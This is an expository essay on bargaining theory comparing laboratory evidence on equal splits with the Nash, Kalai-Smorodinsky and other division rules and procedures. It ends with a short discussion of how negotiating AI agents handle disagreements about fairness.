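Two people dividing a single good rarely waste any of it when both know the amount. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, 99 percent of agreements distributed all 150 hens. In Roth and Malouf's chip experiment, 93 percent of agreements were efficient. More was lost when pairs made no deal. About 14 percent of the hen negotiations failed, compared with 4 percent in the chip experiment and 6 percent in Galeotti and colleagues' experiment. In most of the failed hen negotiations, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other player, even when the other player's first offer was better than that fallback.

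People also gave up strict equality when it helped nobody. In one of Roth and Malouf's lottery games, player 1 could have up to 60 percent of the tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither limit depended on the other player's share. Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on (60, 30), and only one chose (30, 30). Likewise, no more than 9 percent of Galeotti's pairs chose an equal deal when another deal on the list paid at least one person more and nobody less.

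When people negotiate over several issues, they often reach inefficient agreements because each side knows only its own priorities. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, cite a study in which only 10 percent of 90 pairs reached an efficient agreement. In another study, students often settled on an inefficient deal and then did not want to switch when the researchers showed them an efficient one.

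Kersten and Noronha describe a union that bargains over pay and how much its members must produce before they earn a bonus. An analyst finds several packages that are equally good for the union and recommends one that is likely to be efficient. The union's senior negotiator instead offers a package with a large pay concession, because management will notice the concession and feel obliged to respond. This package also leaves the union room to make later offers that look like concessions but give up little. An inefficient offer can therefore be sensible, though it may lead both sides to an inefficient deal.

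Bargaining over all the issues at once helps people reach good agreements. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022) found that pairs could often agree to trade exactly the right issues even without information about each one, but good agreements depended on being able to make deals on bundles of issues. Bill and Jack also needed to bundle objects to reach their trade of seven.

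So it is safe to assume that bargainers will reach an efficient agreement when they can see the frontier. In a negotiation like the tariff talks, efficiency is better seen as what the parties could achieve with good information than as a prediction of what they will do.

### Why equal money attracts agreement

Nydegger and Owen thought that strangers in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a norm they expect to share, which for people in equal positions is equality. But equality has to be measured in some unit, and people do not treat every unit alike. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe an experiment from the year before in which the prizes in a lottery game consisted of chips. Some players knew how many chips were in the other's prize but not what the chips were worth in money. They divided the tickets equally, just like players who knew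 nothing about the other's prize. The agreements changed only when players knew the prize's money value.

Agreements also depend on who knows the prizes. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, gave one player a 20-dollar prize and the other a 5-dollar prize. Equal expected winnings would require giving 80 percent of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Whether agreements moved toward that split depended mainly on whether this player knew both prizes. That makes sense, because this player gains from the argument for equal money and has to raise it.

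Roth and Schoumaker explain the effect by what each side expects the other to accept. They imagine someone who has bargained many times against the experimenter's helpers and has always got 80 percent. If the next opponent knows this, they take a risk by asking for more than 20 percent, because the person has good reason to hold out for 80. Their experiment confirmed that people with different expectations can get different shares in the same game. Equal money payoffs may work the same way, because holding out for more is risky if each side expects the other to insist on equality.

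Expectations cannot explain everything, though. The player who gave up a certain 180 for 100 could have left at any time, whatever the other expected. Some people must dislike unequal results enough to give up money to avoid them, or find it hard to insist on one while a stranger objects by chat. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on bargaining in groups in which free-form chat made equal division more frequent.

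For Ann and Bob, these results suggest a split closer to 50 dollars each than to the 33.33 of Nash's rule or the 38.20 of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Both rules ignore the units of utility, and therefore the comparison of dollars that seems to guide people most. Equalising gains instead does not fully solve the problem, because someone must first decide which gains to equalise. In the experiments, that choice depended on what the players knew about each other, and neither the feasible set nor the fallback contains that information.

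The evidence comes mostly from students who bargained for a few minutes over small sums. Professional negotiators with more at stake and less knowledge of the other side's gains may behave differently.

### A prediction or a standard of fairness

These results count against Nash's rule as a prediction. One defence is that people who care about equality have different utilities from the ones the experimenters assumed, so the rule may still predict correctly when applied to their true utilities. Roth and Malouf reply that a theory has to use utilities that can be measured independently of the bargaining. If researchers may adjust them after seeing the agreement, no result could contradict the theory. Adjusting utilities also fails to explain why adding (120, 40) to a list makes (50, 50) more popular. Galeotti and colleagues point out that this contradicts Nash's rule whatever utilities people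 assign to the deals, as long as those utilities do not depend on what else is on the list.

Experiments do not settle whether the rule is a fair standard. Nydegger and Owen note that irrational behaviour in an experiment does not undermine the logic of an axiom. People may also agree to an unfair division because they are impatient, fear a breakdown or face a forceful partner. Hardly any arbitrator would order a person with a fallback of 180 to accept 100 because a fifth of the pairs in a laboratory agreed to it.

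Money gave the players in these experiments a common measure of their gains, so the results also do not show that people reject scale invariance when no such measure exists. When the players saw only a number of chips with no known value, they ignored the number, as someone who accepts the axiom would. An arbitrator who divides money between people in similar circumstances can therefore take the tendency to choose equal money as a sign of what they consider fair. It is much weaker evidence about a dispute over an office or a treaty, where the two sides have no common measure.

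## When the parties favour different rules

Parties who bargain over money may also disagree about what is fair, and each tends to favour the standard that gives it more. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a dispute between a small company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save 5 million dollars, which the two had to divide. The partner asked for 4 million, arguing that the money would change lives at the small company but was too little for the partner even to announce, so the partner needed 80 percent for both sides to gain about the same utility. The small company answered that if money mattered so little to the partner, the partner could easily give up 80 percent. Each side would then sacrifice about the same utility, compared with getting all 5 million.

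Both sides agreed that a dollar was worth about four times as much to the small company as to its partner. One side equalised gains and the other equalised losses, so their answers differed by 3 million dollars. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would both have split the money evenly, because neither depends on the units of utility. In the end, the partner bought the small company instead.

Nalebuff thinks the sacrifice argument tends to win in practice, and cites Nydegger and Owen's experiment with poker chips. But the pairs in that experiment equalised their gains, so the person with the more valuable chips got half as many as the other. Equal sacrifices would have given that person twice as many.

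Parties who agree on Nash's axioms can still disagree about whether to apply them to gains or to sacrifices. In another of Nalebuff's examples, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe has no use for more than two thirds. Nash's rule gives each of them half. If Abe wanted the whole serving, the problem would be symmetric after rescaling, and his smaller appetite only removes options that the rule would not have chosen. Nalebuff then applies the same axioms to sacrifices, meaning what each person gives up compared with their best case. Bea now gets the third that Abe doesn't want, and they split the rest equally. This leaves Abe with a third, so he will prefer to count gains and Bea sacrifices.

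Nalebuff therefore looks for rules that give the same answer either way. With a weaker form of independence, much like the one Roth proposed in 1977, every efficient rule of this kind lies between the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Peitler's rule, which maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities. In the example of Ann and Bob, Ann's share can then be anything between 25 and 38.20 dollars. Nalebuff offers two further axioms. Each narrows the range to a single rule, but the two rules are at opposite ends of it.

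### Applying both rules until they agree

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed a procedure in which each party names a rule and may claim no more than that rule gives it. Both rules are then applied again to the deals that are left. If Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Bob names Nash's, her claim shrinks towards the Nash point, so she gains nothing by naming a different rule. Van Damme considered all rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant, and under which a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Among these, only Nash's rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached a similar result with a game that lets any number of parties name any rule.

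Van Damme's procedure can waste money when the claims are small. If Ann named Peitler's rule, she would claim only 25 dollars. Bob would still claim 66.67 under Nash's rule, and nobody would get the remaining 8.33. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that the procedure can be inefficient and found a modified version that still favours Nash's rule.

The more serious difficulty is that the procedure keeps removing unchosen deals, and Ann and Bob disagree about whether such removals should matter. Y. Chun changed the procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule passes van Damme's test. Chun's version was also inefficient, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) presents a corrected version in which the same rule wins.

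The procedure in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) raises the fallback at each stage instead of cutting the claims. Suppose the new fallback gives each person the lower of the two utilities that the rules propose for them. After one round it is (57.74, 61.80), and on the short stretch of frontier that remains, both rules give Ann about 35.74 dollars, almost halfway between 33.33 and 38.20. But in this version a person can gain by naming a rule that gives them more. If Ann named the Perles-Maschler rule, which gives her 39.69 dollars, she would get about 36.48.

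So Bob would vote for van Damme's procedure and Ann for Chun's, and they would argue about the procedure instead of the rule. Van Damme's result helps people who already have a reason to negotiate by cutting back claims, but it can't persuade someone who objects to the cuts.

### Bidding for the right to propose

Hervé Moulin's 1984 paper *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* describes an auction that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky point without anyone having to name a rule. Binmore and colleagues summarise the steps. The parties each announce a probability at the same time, and whoever announces the higher one makes the first proposal. The other party can accept it or demand a different deal, even one that gives them everything. If the proposer accepts that demand, a referee holds a lottery that carries it out with the probability the proposer announced. Otherwise both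 get the fallback.

If Bob wins with a bid of 50 percent, Ann can refuse his proposal and take a 50 percent chance of everything, which is worth 50 to her. He therefore has to offer her a utility of 50, which leaves him 75. But if he loses with the same bid, he can be sure of only 50, because Ann may have bid barely more than he did. The table shows what different bids guarantee him.

| Bob's bid | His utility if he proposes | The least he can get if Ann proposes |
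|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.00 | 50.00 |
| 61.8% | 61.80 | 61.80 |
| 70% | 51.00 | 70.00 |

A bid of 61.8 percent guarantees him 61.80 whoever proposes, and no other bid guarantees him as much. The same bid is the safest for Ann, so they end up at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point.

Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an "auctioning of fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense. The auction also favours one side of the dispute as much as van Damme's procedure does. A party that rejects a proposal faces a gamble on its own best case, so the parties' best cases determine the result.

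Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, connect the two rules to real negotiations through a game in which both parties make claims and then say how likely they are to walk away if the other side insists on its claim. The party that names the lower probability proposes a compromise. The other party either accepts it or insists on its original claim, at the risk of getting nothing.

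If nobody can revise a claim, the game leads to the Nash point. Suppose Ann claims 61.80 and Bob claims 66.67. Ann would rather accept Bob's terms than insist on hers if the risk of collapse is above 6.6 percent. The same limit for Bob is 7.3 percent, so he can name a risk of 7 percent, which is high enough to make Ann give way but too low to make him give way. This gives each side a reason to moderate its claim until the limits are equal, as in the earlier argument about who risks more by holding out.

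If the parties can revise their claims freely, a greedy claim does no harm, so both claim everything. The rest of the game then works like Moulin's auction and leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky point. When some revisions are possible, features of both arguments usually combine. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn mention several things that can make claims hard to revise, such as a negotiator's mandate, the cost of changing plans, or the hopes that an opening claim has raised. The parties can often tell whether an opening demand will be hard to take back, so they would do better to examine that than each other's favourite rule. They would still have to believe that the game resembles their own talks.

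### Offering a set of deals

An arbitrator may not know the parties' preferences well enough to apply either rule. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, imagine two Roman consuls who disagree about policy and a senate that doesn't know what either of them wants. The first consul proposes a set of policies. The second can choose one of them, or reject the set and propose another at least as large, from which the first must choose.

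Suppose Ann goes first in dividing 100 dollars with Bob, and the size of a set of splits is its width in dollars. She offers Bob every split that gives her at least 60 dollars, a set 40 dollars wide. The most he can get by accepting is 40 dollars. He does better by rejecting it and offering every split that gives her at most 40, which is an equally wide set. She then takes 40 and leaves him 60. If she instead offers every split that gives her at least 50, he gets 50 whether he accepts or rejects it. She can't do better, so they split the money equally.

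Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure always leads to a compromise, which they define as an option that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible. A party's score for an option is the fraction of all options that the party likes no better than that one. The scores depend only on how each party ranks the options, so Ann's caution about gambles no longer puts her at a disadvantage.

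The result depends heavily on which options are available and how the arbitrator measures the width of a set. If the arbitrator measured width in Ann's utility instead of dollars, the midpoint would be a utility of 50, which she gets from 25 dollars. If a fund may not pay Bob more than 70 dollars, Ann's possible shares run from 30 to 100 dollars, and the procedure gives her 65. Even the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her only 50.34 in that case. Dollars are an obvious measure for dividing money, but few policies have an obvious measure, so the consuls could argue about which to use just as Ann and Bob argue about the rule.

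### The cheapest norm to enforce

In many societies people follow an existing norm instead of choosing a rule for each negotiation. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms would be easiest to maintain. Suppose two people are making something worth 100 dollars, which either can steal before it is finished and sell for 60. If neither trusts the other, each will try to steal it first, and together they lose 40 dollars. A norm against stealing prevents this if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Someone who expects to get 30 dollars from finishing the work needs a penalty of at least 30 dollars, while someone who expects 50 needs a penalty of only 10. An equal split therefore works with the smallest penalty.

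Other sanctions make different splits easiest to sustain. Suppose a person can try to grab any amount, but risks ending cooperation and getting nothing. If the risk is the same for any grab, taking everything is most tempting, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky split is the easiest to sustain. If the risk starts at zero and rises with the amount grabbed, small grabs are most tempting, and the Nash split is the easiest to sustain. The table shows how strong each sanction would have to be to stop both Ann and Bob from grabbing more.

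| Ann's dollars | Penalty for stealing | Fixed risk of collapse | Added risk for the first dollar grabbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.33 (Nash) | $26.67 | 42.3% | 1.50% |
| 38.20 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | $21.80 | 38.2% | 1.62% |
| 50.00 (equal money) | $10.00 | 50.0% | 2.00% |

Tatur also asks which splits could be the cheapest to sustain under some sanction of this general kind. For Ann and Bob, these are the splits that give Ann between 29.29 and 50 dollars, so the largest-sum split, which gives her 25, is never the cheapest. Sanctions can also differ between people. If stealing costs one of the two an extra 5 dollars, the cheapest split gives that person 47.50 and the other 52.50.

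This approach compares splits within a single problem, so it doesn't need an axiom about what happens when options appear or disappear. It assumes that societies end up with norms that are easy to enforce. Ann and Bob could use it to settle their argument only if they knew how people around them punish someone who breaks a deal.

### When neither side gives way

If Ann insists on 38.20 dollars and Bob refuses to give her more than 33.33, they both get nothing, although either split would be far better for both.

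*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure in software agents that learn separately before they meet. In one game, two agents can choose a deal worth (4, 1) or one worth (2, 2), and they get nothing if their choices differ. An agent trained to maximise the sum insists on the first deal, and one trained to maximise the smaller payoff insists on the second. Agents that could switch between several rules cooperated significantly more often, but a partner can exploit this by sticking to the rule that suits it. Language models seem too willing to agree. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers, whereas people made concessions out of fairness and agents programmed to maximise their surplus often refused. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation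 Support* (2026) reviews evidence that training agents only to maximise reward can make their deals lopsided, and concludes that designers should enforce fairness limits while the agents negotiate.

The online post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests a way to be flexible without rewarding self-serving ideas of fairness. You accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Suppose Ann takes 33 dollars, Bob takes 61.50, and they throw away the other 5.50 because they disagree about which split is fair. Ann gets less than the 33.33 that Bob considers fair for her, and Bob gets less than the 61.80 that Ann considers fair for him, so both can accept, and neither has gained by holding a different view.

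One reader proposed a less wasteful version in which each side gets exactly what the other considers fair. Ann would get 33.33 dollars and Bob 61.80, with 4.87 left over. Another reader objected that this version doesn't discourage exaggeration. If Ann claimed that 50 dollars was her fair share, she would still get 33.33, but Bob would drop to 50, so only goodwill would stop her. Under the original proposal, a greedier claim also reduces the claimant's own share. The first reader also noted that the parties could still negotiate over the leftover money, and that threats could return at that stage.
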